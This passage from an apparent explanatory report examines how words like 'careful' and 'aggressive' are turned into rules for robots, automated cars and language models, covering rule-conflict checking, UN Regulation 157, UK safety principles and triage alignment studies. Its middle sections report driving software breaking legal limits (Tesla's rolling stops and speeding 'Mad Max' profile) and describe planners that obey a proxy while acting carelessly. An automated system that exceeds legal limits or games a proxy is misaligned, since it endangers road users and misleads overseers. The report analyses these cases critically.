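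Software can also check the rules for conflicts before anyone builds the robot. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home-care robot. When a smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call the emergency services within two minutes. When it finds someone on the floor, it must call within four minutes, but if the person does not assent, it must not call during those four minutes. Suppose the robot finds someone on the floor who does not assent, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The rules then conflict, because the alarm requires a call within three minutes of finding the person, while the lack of assent forbids one until four minutes have passed.

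*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "situational conflict" for a case where a robot has broken no rule so far but, given what is happening around it, can do nothing next that satisfies all the rules. A program can search systematically for these conflicts, which people could easily miss when reading the rules one at a time.

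Calinescu and colleagues suggest resolving the conflict by shortening the ban on calling to one minute, so that the robot always has time to respond to the alarm. However, a refusal would then prevent a call for only one minute even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke would also resolve the conflict, and it would leave the original protection in place. The program can show that either repair works, but people have to decide how long a refusal should count.

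A conflict check would probably miss the problem in the supply robot's rule. Both exceptions belong to one rule and the later one takes priority, so the robot always has exactly one instruction. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that looks for five kinds of fault, including sets of rules that permit an undesirable action. The tool could show that the rockfall exception allows the robot to pass within two metres of a person at more than 3 km/h, but only if the group has thought to list that as undesirable.

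Conflicts can also arise when a person changes an instruction during a task. In an example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a system is monitoring a patient's vital signs outdoors when a new consent profile takes effect and rules out this tracking. Continuing would ignore the patient's consent, but stopping would leave the patient unmonitored. The checking tool found this conflict. A commander could cause a similar conflict by radioing "keep away from the houses" when the robot is already between them.

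A robot also has to follow the rules while it is running. De Sanctis and colleagues tested their enforcement software on 750 simulated cases with randomly chosen conditions, and it selected the expected action in every case. This is good evidence that the software applies the rules correctly, but not that the rules capture what patients or carers value, because the researchers derived the expected actions from the same rules.

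### The same value in another place

The supply robot's rule would need changes before use elsewhere. Verdiesen (2024) explains why in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, using the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's value hierarchy. A value, such as safety, is at the top. Below it are norms, which describe what respecting the value involves, and below those are design requirements that engineers can build and test. A norm should be an appropriate and sufficient response to the value. A requirement should specify where it applies, its aim and how to achieve it.

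The lower levels do not follow logically from the upper ones. People who agree about safety can still choose different norms, and choosing well requires knowledge of the setting. A commander can also read the hierarchy from the bottom up, for example by asking which norm a 3 km/h limit in the software serves and which value that norm serves.

Verdiesen's example is drones, which were originally designed for military use. Soldiers who fly drones over deserted regions interpret safety differently from the organisers of a show with 300 drones in formation above a football stadium. The show may need stricter rules on distance, which could lead to different rotors and to software that warns when a drone comes too close. The value is safety in both cases, but the norms and requirements differ.

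The supply robot could need equally different requirements on a single journey. These are again illustrative:

| Place | Norm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Village lane | Give people time to move aside | At most 3 km/h within 5 metres of a person |
| Clinic corridor | Don't obstruct patients | Pull over when a stretcher approaches |
| Empty hill track | Don't lose the load | At most 5 km/h on steep ground |

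Verdiesen places this interpretation before each deployment and a review of the system's conduct afterwards, and uses the results in the next deployment. This takes time, so a commander in a hurry may want to reuse the rules from the last village. That may be reasonable, but somebody should first check that the roads and customs are similar.

Technical standards can supply some of the numbers. Verdiesen cites an argument by Peter Kroes and Van de Poel that nobody can measure values objectively, because choosing the measure requires further value judgements. Committees of experts make such judgements when they write standards, although standards may lag behind new technology. For example, a committee might set a safe speed near pedestrians, which requires deciding how much risk counts as safe.

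### Cases nobody foresaw

Even within one village, cases will arise that the rule's writers didn't consider. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of rules "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car, and a dictionary won't settle the matter. The rule's writers wanted a quiet park, but they hadn't considered how much quiet they would give up for children who enjoy toy cars. They have to decide that when the case arises.

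The same thing can happen to the condition "when a person is within 5 metres". A man on a motorcycle might ride alongside the robot for a kilometre, or a family might be sitting indoors behind a thin wall. A villager might walk up to the robot because she wants the medicine. A human driver would notice these cases are odd and might ask the commander about them, but the robot's software classifies each one as "person within 5 metres" or not and carries on.

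Exceptions become hard to manage as the list grows. Ten exceptions form 45 pairs, any of which might conflict, and their ten conditions can be true or false in 1,024 combinations. Ranking the exceptions gives the robot an answer for every combination, including the many that nobody has examined. A commander who finds this unacceptable may prefer to leave value words such as "aggressive" out of the order and make such decisions personally.

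Computing time is a smaller problem. In the tests by De Sanctis and colleagues, the robot received its instruction after 76 milliseconds on average. The supply robot, moving at 3 km/h, would travel about six centimetres in that time. The rule engine's running time grows roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, so doubling the number of clauses makes it take about four times as long. For sets about as large as Autocar, a published set of 39 rules, the engine took only about 15 milliseconds.

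In 2022, Townsend and colleagues accepted that no list of exceptions would be complete. They cite Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for every conceivable circumstance, and they argue that a principle with every exception built in would be too long to learn or use. In their view, people can always extend the list when they have a reason to. This is a reasonable reply as long as the robot can wait for someone to do so. In the lane beneath the slope it can't, so it also needs a fallback, such as stopping in the nearest safe place and calling the commander, for cases that its rules cover badly. Those cases are difficult to recognise, because a rule that covers a case badly still gives the robot an instruction.

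### When the proxy fails

A rule can also fail in a case that its writers foresaw, because they chose a proxy that doesn't always match the value. The home-care robot that Calinescu and colleagues describe treats a lack of assent as a refusal, which usually protects the user's autonomy. But an unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would leave her on the floor and not call for help, even though she never refused it.

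The checking software found this fault because the developers had recorded that the robot must be able to get help for an unresponsive person. They changed the exception so that it applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot now needs a way to tell whether someone is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting a reply. A better proxy often requires extra capabilities like this, and it may have faults of its own, since someone who is conscious but deaf might not reply.

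Rules about distance and speed can prevent careful behaviour and permit careless behaviour. If a villager has fallen and asks the robot to bring her the first-aid kit it is carrying, staying two metres away follows the rule but does not help her. The robot could also frighten a villager while obeying the rule, by approaching at 15 km/h and braking hard to reach 3 km/h exactly five metres from her. Planning software that searches for the fastest permitted route may well produce this behaviour, since every metre at the higher speed saves time. An engineer can add a limit on braking, but the software may then produce some other permitted behaviour that nobody would call careful.

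Such failures won't appear in the robot's own records, because the robot will have kept to every limit. The commander needs evidence that doesn't depend on the proxy, and the simplest source is the villagers. If they complain about a run in which the robot broke no rule, the group should reconsider the distance and speed it chose.

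## "Careful" and "assertive" in automated driving

The supply robot's rule used made-up distances and speeds. Regulators of road vehicles have had to agree on real ones, because "careful" is part of the legal test for cars that drive themselves. Tesla has offered "assertive" as a setting drivers can choose. Both words now affect how cars behave on public roads, and some of the consequences are on record in regulations, recall papers and complaints.

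### Two simulated careful drivers

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes for long periods without driver input. It allows speeds up to 130 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It must also pose no unreasonable risk, defined as more overall risk than a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully.

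Applying this requires deciding which collisions a careful driver would have prevented, and an annex to the regulation offers two simulated drivers for doing so. Engineers run a traffic scenario through one of them. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the scenario counts as preventable and the automated system must avoid the crash too. If the simulated driver crashes, the scenario counts as unpreventable, although according to the annex an automated system may still avoid some of these crashes. The scenarios are a car cutting in, a car ahead suddenly leaving the lane, and a car ahead suddenly braking.

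One of the simulated drivers only reacts. Its reaction begins when the centre of a neighbouring car is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, since cars normally wander that far. It takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s². The simulated driver treats a cut-in as dangerous only if the cars would collide in less than two seconds at their present speeds.

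The other simulated driver anticipates danger. It also takes 0.75 seconds to start braking, but it has no separate period for judging the risk, and it brakes in proportion to that risk. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² if the gap is merely short, and at up to 6 m/s² if a crash is close. It allows for the car in front suddenly braking at 7 m/s², and aims to leave two metres between the cars when both have stopped.

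### One cut-in with the regulation's numbers

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car in the next lane, at 40 km/h, starts to move in front of it. The gap between them closes at 20 km/h, or 5.6 m/s. Whether a careful driver would avoid a crash depends on the size of that gap when the slower car has drifted 0.375 metres sideways.

The reacting driver uses up distance in three stages. With *v* as the closing speed and *a* as his full braking, he needs a gap of

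*d* = 1.15*v* + (0.6*v* − 0.06*a*) + (*v* − 0.3*a*)² / (2*a*)

The first term is the distance lost before he brakes, which is 6.4 metres. The second is the distance lost while the braking builds up, 2.9 metres. The third is the distance he still needs to match the other car's speed, 0.7 metres. The total is 10 metres, so he avoids the crash if the gap is longer.

The same calculation for the anticipating driver, with his gentler maximum but without the 0.4 seconds of judging, gives about 8 metres. The drivers differ even more at longer distances:

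| Gap when the car has drifted 0.375 m | Reacting driver | Anticipating driver |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Does nothing yet | Does nothing yet |
| 35 m | Does nothing yet | Slows at about 2.2 m/s² |
| 20 m | Does nothing yet | Brakes at 4 m/s² |
| 9 m | Brakes hard and hits the other car | Brakes hard and misses it by about a metre |
| 7 m | Hits the other car | Hits the other car |

These figures assume that the road is dry, the slower car holds a steady speed, and both drivers are timed from the same moment. On those assumptions, only one of the regulation's two careful drivers could prevent a collision after a cut-in at 9 metres.

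The main text of the regulation also has a formula for cut-ins that applies to the system directly. It uses the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap divided by the closing speed, measured when the intruding car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The system must avoid the crash if

TTC > *v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The fraction is the time needed to brake at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allows for delay. In the example, the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. The formula applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 4 metres. If the movement becomes visible at the 0.375-metre drift, the limit at that point is about 8.5 metres. The regulation has three numerical versions of careful driving, which in this case give limits of roughly 8, 8.5 and 10 metres.

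*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tested the two simulated drivers on 38 cut-ins that had nearly caused crashes during a study of everyday driving. Both behaved rather differently from the real drivers. One generally braked later than they had and crashed in three cases. An authority that used it as a benchmark would have classed those three cases as unpreventable, although a real driver had avoided a crash in each. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simulated drivers, because a collection of near-crashes leaves out people who failed to avoid a crash. Still, the numbers in a regulation can be precise without accurately describing careful people.

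### "Careful and competent" in British law

Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the transport secretary to prepare principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", but the Act doesn't define a careful driver by reaction time or braking. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, the law already uses the "careful and competent" benchmark to assess human drivers.

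The UK government published the ten draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026) in June 2026. A self-driving vehicle should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, keep control, respond to hazards early, adapt to the road and weather, and behave predictably. It should make roads safer for everyone and interact safely with other road users, especially vulnerable ones, and with the emergency services. It should drive itself only within the limits of its design, and its makers should take account of the territory where it will operate. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the government plans to lay the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). Until Parliament approves a statement, the draft shows only how the government would like to interpret "careful".

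Before drafting the principles, the government asked for evidence on what "careful and competent" means, but no clear definition emerged. People in six public workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous but could readily describe the behaviour they expected, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed. One participant suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar benchmark for automated lane keeping, which would define a careful and competent driver as one skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Assessors could then observe how people who meet that standard drive.

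The draft also narrows the group of human drivers against which "careful" is judged. Under its tenth principle, any comparison should be with sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers in comparable places and circumstances. This is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government declined, partly because self-driving vehicles in Britain haven't yet driven far enough to test whether they meet one. If careful drivers had one serious crash per million miles, a fleet would have to drive about three million miles without a serious crash before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate was no worse. Collision figures also arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a vehicle on the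 road. Crash rates also vary by type of road, so a fleet could meet a national target by driving mostly on motorways.

### Rules and standards

Regulation 157's formula is a rule, and "careful and competent" is a standard. A rule specifies in advance what counts as compliance. Regulation 157, for example, requires a car at 60 km/h to keep at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the car in front. A standard names the quality required and leaves somebody to judge whether particular conduct had it. The choice between them largely determines who makes the value judgement and when. A committee writing a rule makes it once, before anybody drives, while an assessor or a court applying a standard makes it repeatedly, with the facts of each case available.

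An engineer can easily test a design against a rule and knows from it what to build, but the rule also applies in cases where it makes no sense. A standard can cover a case that nobody foresaw, but an engineer may learn only afterwards that a design didn't meet it. Regulation 157 uses both, with the standard as the general requirement and the formulas for a few common situations. For cut-ins that don't meet the formula's conditions, it accepts that the system might not always avoid a collision.

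More recent rules rely less on fixed formulas. In June 2026 a UN forum approved rules for automated driving systems in general, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The version for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals is draft Regulation 185, which the United Nations (2026) circulated on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months. As a "general concept", the draft requires systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and manufacturers must explain how they interpret this. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they may use a simulated reference driver, a set of behaviours, or both, and no single approach is presumed to be better.

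Under this system, manufacturers must make a safety case to get approval. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the US law firm Sidley, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. A safety case gives manufacturers room to handle situations that a formula would miss. It also lets them propose what "careful" means for their own vehicles, so the outcome depends heavily on how well the authority can challenge the argument.

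After engineers turn a standard into rules or weights for the software, an assessor can still judge the result by the original standard. A commander could likewise review each of the supply robot's runs by whether it was "careful". A robot that raced up to the five-metre line and braked hard would fail that review even though it had followed its rule.

### The "Assertive" profile and the rolling stop

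Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that can steer, brake and change lanes under a human driver's supervision. An early test version offered three profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive, according to Motor Authority's *Tesla recalls almost 54,000 vehicles due to self-driving system*. In Assertive, the car followed the one in front more closely and changed lanes more often to keep up its speed, according to CarExpert's *US authority issues recall for Tesla's rolling stop feature*. It could also pass a stop sign without stopping completely.

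Tesla described this "rolling stop" to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). It worked only at all-way stops, where traffic from every direction has to stop, and only if the driver had enabled it in the profile settings. The car had to be moving at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h), visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also had to have detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

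Press accounts differ on which profiles allowed rolling stops. Motor Authority mentions only Assertive, but The Drive's *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs* also includes Average. Tesla's report to NHTSA dates the feature to October 2020, a year earlier than some press accounts do.

The design resembles a rule with a defeater, in that the car stops at the sign unless all these conditions hold. Most of the conditions concern safety and seem sensible. But state laws require a complete stop, and the feature appeared to violate them, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2022). The rule's writers added an exception they had no authority to make, then let the driver turn it on through a menu of driving styles.

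The conditions also rely on what the car has detected, so "No relevant pedestrians detected" can be satisfied even when a pedestrian is there. A complete stop gives the driver and the cameras more time to notice a cyclist they have missed, so it is most useful when the car's information is wrong. Stopping is careful in the sense of finding out more before acting, and the rolling stop removed this kind of care when the car's information already seemed sufficient.

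Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on a recall on 20 January. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and a software update disabled the rolling-stop function. NHTSA was concerned that rolling stops might increase the risk of a collision, though Tesla said it knew of no collisions or injuries related to the function. The recall didn't require Tesla to remove the profiles.

### Faster profiles and the regulators' response

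Tesla has since added faster profiles, including Mad Max, introduced in version 14.1.2 in October 2025. Tesla's release note, quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, says Mad Max has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", another profile. The update also included a slower profile, Sloth, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Auto Regulator Seeks Details on Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode*. The note compares Mad Max with Hurry but doesn't give a maximum speed, so a driver can't tell from it whether the car will stay within the speed limit.

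Particle.news reported that owners soon posted videos of cars using FSD at 85 mph in a 65 mph zone and at 65 mph in a 35 mph zone. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* also relayed reports of cars that failed to stop at stop signs. Videos that owners choose to post aren't a fair sample of how the system drives, but a few are enough to show that the software didn't always keep cars within the posted limit.

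NHTSA asked Tesla for more information about Mad Max and said that the person behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for driving the vehicle and obeying traffic laws. The agency had opened an investigation that month into 2.9 million Teslas with FSD, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. These figures cover FSD as a whole and don't show whether the faster profiles were more dangerous than the slower ones. To compare the profiles, investigators would need to know which one each car was using and how many miles drivers had covered in each.

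Another owner complained to NHTSA about the Standard profile (vindecoder.site, *2026 Tesla Model Y Complaint*, 2025). The owner wrote that drivers could cap the car's speed in the previous version at, for example, 10% above the posted limit, but that version 14 no longer allowed this in the Standard profile and the car often sped on highways. If this unverified account is right, the update removed a limit that the driver had set separately and left the speed to the profile.

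NHTSA's statement depends on FSD being an assistance system. Under UN Regulation 171, drivers using such systems likewise "always remain responsible" for controlling the vehicle. A driver who chooses Mad Max is therefore responsible when the software speeds. The driver can brake at any time, but has to notice the speeding first.

This arrangement can't work for a vehicle with nobody at the wheel, and the rules drafted in 2026 put the duty on the system and its maker. The first of Britain's draft principles is that self-driving vehicles should comply with traffic laws, including speed limits. UN News reported that the new UN rules require manufacturers to demonstrate compliance with traffic rules. A profile that regularly exceeded the limit would be hard to reconcile with either requirement.

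### Limits that the setting cannot change

Let *θ* be the style setting, from 0 for the most cautious to 1 for the most assertive, and let *S* be the set of behaviours that the law and the engineers allow. The setting can harmlessly choose among the behaviours in *S*, but it becomes harmful if it changes *S*, so *S* must be the same for every value of *θ*.

The gap to the car in front shows how this could work. Suppose a manufacturer allows a longest gap of 3 seconds and uses Regulation 157's minimum for 60 km/h as the shortest. The software could then choose

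gap = 1.6 + (1 − *θ*) × (3 − 1.6) seconds

The car follows at 50 metres in the most cautious setting and 26.7 metres in the most assertive, and the slider can't bring it any closer. The rolling-stop setting, by contrast, went beyond the legal limit, allowing the car to cross the stop line at up to 9 km/h when the law required a full stop.

Ali and Arkin's Aggressiveness slider had no such minimum either, so the operator had to stop raising it in time. With fixed limits, an operator who raises the setting too high makes the robot impatient but does not make it hit a chair. An engineer can check this before a mission by running the software at both ends of the scale and comparing the results with a list of things that must never change.

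For the supply robot, the fixed part might be a minimum distance of 2 metres from people and a maximum speed of 3 km/h near them. "Carefully" could mean 4 metres and 1.5 km/h, while "aggressively" would mean 2 metres and 3 km/h. The commander can choose either word, from a menu or by speaking to the robot, without remembering the other limits.

Fixed limits still need to be safe for a robot that always operates right at them. A committee that sets a minimum distance may expect most drivers to leave more, but an assertive setting keeps the vehicle at the minimum all the time, and possibly at several limits at once, such as the shortest gap in front during the fastest permitted lane change. Keeping to the limits also depends on accurate measurement, since a car that misreads a speed sign will follow the wrong limit.

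### How assertive a careful vehicle should be

Some assertiveness is part of careful driving. A car that hesitates at every junction holds up the traffic behind it and is hard for other drivers to predict. Several provisions of Regulation 157 reflect this. An automated car has to complete a lane change without undue delay. If another car cuts in, the automated car must restore the proper gap without braking harshly, because each driver behind may brake a little harder than the one in front until traffic stops. The anticipating driver, who slows for a car 35 metres ahead, is being careful towards that car but may set off this kind of braking among the drivers behind.

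A car that keeps larger gaps has fewer chances to change lanes. At 60 km/h, Regulation 157's minimum gap in front is 1.6 seconds, and a following car at the same speed must be at least 1 second behind. With a car 4.5 metres long, this requires an opening of about 2.9 seconds between two cars in the next lane. A cautious profile that required 2.5 seconds in front and 2 behind would need about 4.8 seconds. If the openings vary at random around an average of two seconds, about one in four is long enough for the minimum gaps, but only about one in eleven is long enough for the cautious profile. The cautious car may spend a long time behind a lorry, or have to stop at the end of a slip road, which is dangerous.

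The regulation also lets a car inconvenience others more when it has a more serious reason for a manoeuvre. When an automated car changes lanes in ordinary driving, it must not make an approaching car brake at more than 3 m/s². When it has to reach a safe stopping place because the driver hasn't taken over or something serious has failed, it may aim for a limit of 3.7 m/s². A commander might reasonably make a similar allowance for a supply robot carrying urgent medicine, as long as somebody fixes the higher limit in advance.

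There is less evidence on how people react to cautious vehicles. One respondent told the UK government that if self-driving vehicles drove too cautiously, human drivers might drive more aggressively around them. This is plausible, since drivers stuck behind a slow vehicle are tempted to overtake, but it is only a prediction. Pedestrians may also react. If the villagers learn that the supply robot always waits, they have no reason to let it through, and on a busy market day it may not arrive.

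None of this is much of an argument for speeding. Over 20 miles, driving at 85 mph instead of 65 saves a little over four minutes but gives the car 71% more kinetic energy in a crash. In the reported case of 65 mph in a 35 mph zone, the car has about three and a half times the energy it would have at the limit. A vehicle can avoid obstructing others without speeding by accepting reasonable openings and moving off promptly.

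Another objection is that the driver who selects Assertive saves time, while the cyclist at the intersection shares the danger without having been asked. Other road users also can't see which profile a car is using, so they can't adjust to it as they might to a driver who is visibly in a hurry. The same would be true in the village. The commander might choose "aggressively" for a good reason, such as a patient who needs the medicine within the hour, but the people in the lane would see only that the robot was approaching faster than it did the day before.

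## Language models told to act aggressively or carefully

Every method described so far requires somebody to decide what "careful" means before the robot can act on it, by choosing a weight, setting a distance or listing exceptions. A large language model can take the word itself as input. Developers train such a model to predict the next word in large amounts of text, then train it further on examples of useful answers. Its response to "careful" depends on how people used the word in that text and on those later examples. Nobody writes a definition that an engineer could find in the code.

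Armed forces are interested because commanders already give orders in ordinary language. The US Defense Innovation Unit has announced a $100 million prize challenge for software that turns speech or text into tasks for several autonomous vehicles, according to Maritime Magazines' *Team Players*. A general involved in the challenge wants people to command in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". Freestone's paper for the Australian Army, *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, describes software agents that would use a language model to translate such instructions into a form machines can execute.

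A language model is also trained on public text, which Holder's robots lacked. That text contains much of the cultural layer of implicit intent, such as the expectation that people come before cargo, and some of the military layer, because armies publish their manuals. It doesn't mention the vehicle that this commander lost on the hill track last winter, so somebody would have to add that to the instructions.

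### Three ways to use the word

An engineer could convey "careful" to the supply robot by putting the word in a language model's prompt, by having the model translate it into settings, or by training a system on labelled examples.

| Method | What happens | What an engineer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The model reads the order, the situation and the options, and picks an option | The instructions and the model's stated reasons |
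| Translation into settings | The model turns "careful" into values such as a top speed, and ordinary planning software drives | The values |
| Learning from examples | People label past choices by how careful they were, and the system applies the pattern to new ones | The labels, and sometimes a score for each option |

Prompting takes the least work, since an operator can switch from "carefully" to "aggressively" by changing one word. With translation, the language model does not steer the robot directly. Learning from examples suits a commander who recognises careful driving but struggles to describe it.

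### Prompting a model to avoid risk

Much of the experimental evidence on prompting comes from medical triage, the decision about whom to treat first. In the Moment, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), studies decisions on which experts disagree and no answer is plainly right. Some of the teams DARPA (2023) selected measure how trusted people decide, while others, including the US software company Kitware, build programs that decide similarly. The programme defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the system (Turek, *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*).

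The programme describes decision-makers by their attributes. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents 62 triage scenarios covering six of these attributes: risk aversion, fairness, utilitarianism, moral desert, continuing care and focus on protocol. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled each answer as high or low on an attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. The prompt to the language model defined the attribute and described how a person with a high or low level of it behaves.

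Risk aversion is the closest of the six to "careful". Hu and colleagues define it as a tendency to avoid uncertainty and prefer actions whose outcomes vary less, even if the average result is somewhat worse. In one scenario, a medic with an inexperienced assistant receives six casualties. They can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance of survival. Or they can split the patients, so that the medic's three have a high chance and the assistant's three have a low one. The dataset labels splitting the patients as the risk-averse choice.

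Some invented figures help to explain the label. Suppose a high chance of survival is 90%, a moderate one 50% and a low one 10%, and each patient's survival is independent of the others'. Both plans save three people on average. The number of survivors has a standard deviation of about 1.2 if the medics treat everyone together and 0.7 if they split the patients, so splitting gives a more predictable total. But splitting leaves three patients with a 10% chance each, and many people would call it more careful to give everyone a 50% chance. A model can therefore match the label perfectly and still not do what a particular commander means by "careful".

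Hu and colleagues tested four small open models: Falcon and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion. On a two-option question, a model that ignores the target is right half the time because it gives the same answer whether the target is high or low. The larger Llama 2 scored about 50% without a target in the prompt. With one, it gave the intended answer 79.6% of the time for high targets and 76.1% for low ones. Falcon did not improve with either high or low targets.

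In the risk-averse run of the six-casualty scenario, Llama 2 chose to split the patients. Its stated reason was that treating all six together would probably lower the overall survival rate, but the scenario does not include this information. Shattuck's battalion commanders accepted some similar answers from subordinates who had reached the expected decision by misreading the facts.

### Voting against the opposite

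Adding a vote across opposite prompts raised the larger Llama 2's scores to 83.0% and 86.4%. The researchers asked the model five times with the intended prompt and five times with the opposite one. Each answer to the intended prompt counted as a vote for the option chosen, and each answer to the opposite prompt as a vote against it. Repeating only the intended prompt brought no gain, so the improvement came from the contrast.

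This voting method can fail a commander who wants a particular level of care. Suppose a crowd blocks the supply robot's road, and the robot can wait or drive on. Under "careful", the model answers "wait" four times out of five. Under "aggressive", it answers "wait" all five times. Subtracting the "aggressive" votes from the "careful" votes gives waiting a score of 4 − 5 = −1 and driving on a score of 1 − 0 = +1. The "careful" robot therefore drives into the crowd, although nine of the ten answers were to wait.

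With two options and equal numbers of samples, the method always chooses opposite options for "careful" and "aggressive" unless the votes tie. This helps on a test where the two targets always have different correct answers. On a real mission, both words should often lead to the same action. An engineer could allow for this by subtracting votes only when the model's answers to the two prompts clearly differ.

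### Newer models and moderate targets

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Kitware, tested newer models on the same triage dataset. It compared four prompted general-purpose models with Kaleido, a model that other researchers had trained on a dataset about human values. Kaleido scores how relevant an attribute is to each option and whether the option supports or opposes it.

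| Model | Risk aversion | Average of six attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 50.0% | 65.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 56.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 87.5% | 75.3% |
| Kaleido, largest version | 87.5% | 82.6% |

Without a target, all four general-purpose models scored 50% on risk aversion. The smaller Llama also scored 50% with one, so the prompt had no measurable effect on it. The test has only eight risk-aversion scenarios, each with a high and a low target, so each model's score is based on 16 answers. The prompted models got 8, 9, 10 and 14 right. Even 14 out of 16 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 64% and 97%, so the table is a poor guide to which model to buy. It does suggest that the same word can have quite different effects in different models.

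Commanders also want moderate amounts of care, which a test with only high and low targets cannot measure. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) used three levels of risk tolerance: none, moderate and high. The study, also part of In the Moment, posed each of 1,000 questions about choosing among four insurance plans once for each level. GPT-5 matched the target's choice 89.5% of the time. GPT-4 and an older kind of program that looks up similar past decisions each matched it 89.2% of the time.

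Both language models were nearly perfect at the extremes and weaker in the middle. GPT-5 averaged 89.5% across the three levels, so even with perfect scores at both extremes, its accuracy on the moderate target must have been at least about 68% (3 × 89.5 − 200), and it was probably not much higher. The older program did better on the moderate target. A model can meet an extreme target by always choosing the option at one end, but for a moderate target it has to judge how far to go. Mainali and colleagues found it hard to describe moderate risk tolerance without using words that also fit the extremes. With the older program, an engineer can set the target directly to 0.4 or 0.6.

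The correct answers for the moderate target are uncertain. A neural network estimated each plan's implied risk tolerance from data with four combinations of high and low labels, and no moderately cautious person confirmed the results. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the newest model tested in these triage and insurance studies. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may handle "moderately careful" better, but the good results at the extremes are no evidence that they do.

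### Learning from scored examples

Instead of asking a model to make a careful choice, an engineer can ask it how careful each option is and let a simple formula choose. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, gave a model five similar cases that people had already labelled, then asked it to score all the new options on one attribute at a time. A program then picked the option with the smallest distance from the target,

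distance = √Σ(*sᵢ* − *tᵢ*)²

where *sᵢ* is the option's score on attribute *i* and *tᵢ* is the score that the user wants. The model itself keeps its original weights and learns the scale only from the examples in the prompt.

They tested this on two collections of answers, one labelled for moral values such as care and loyalty and the other for qualities such as helpfulness and length. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, plain prompting found the best match on moral values 54.8% of the time, and scoring found it 58.9% of the time. On the other collection, prompting found it 57.2% of the time and scoring 68.4%. Random choice would be right about half the time, and even scoring made many mistakes.

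Prompting did worse as the target included more attributes. On the collection about helpfulness and length, it did no better than chance when the target specified all five attributes. Prompted models also had trouble aiming for low values, apparently because their training favours answers that score high. A commander who wants a robot to be less careful than usual might run into the same bias. Adding solved examples to the plain prompt did not significantly improve results, but examples helped when the model used them as a scale for scoring.

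In triage, adding a scoring system to a model improved its average match with the target by 31%, according to a poster by Kitware (2025). The match improved for most targets but not all, and labelled examples reduced the errors in the system's scores.

Applied to the supply robot, the formula could produce an odd choice. Suppose the commander wants a lot of care for people, a fair amount for the load, and little speed. The scores here are invented:

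| Option | Care for people | Care for the load | Speed | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's target | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | |
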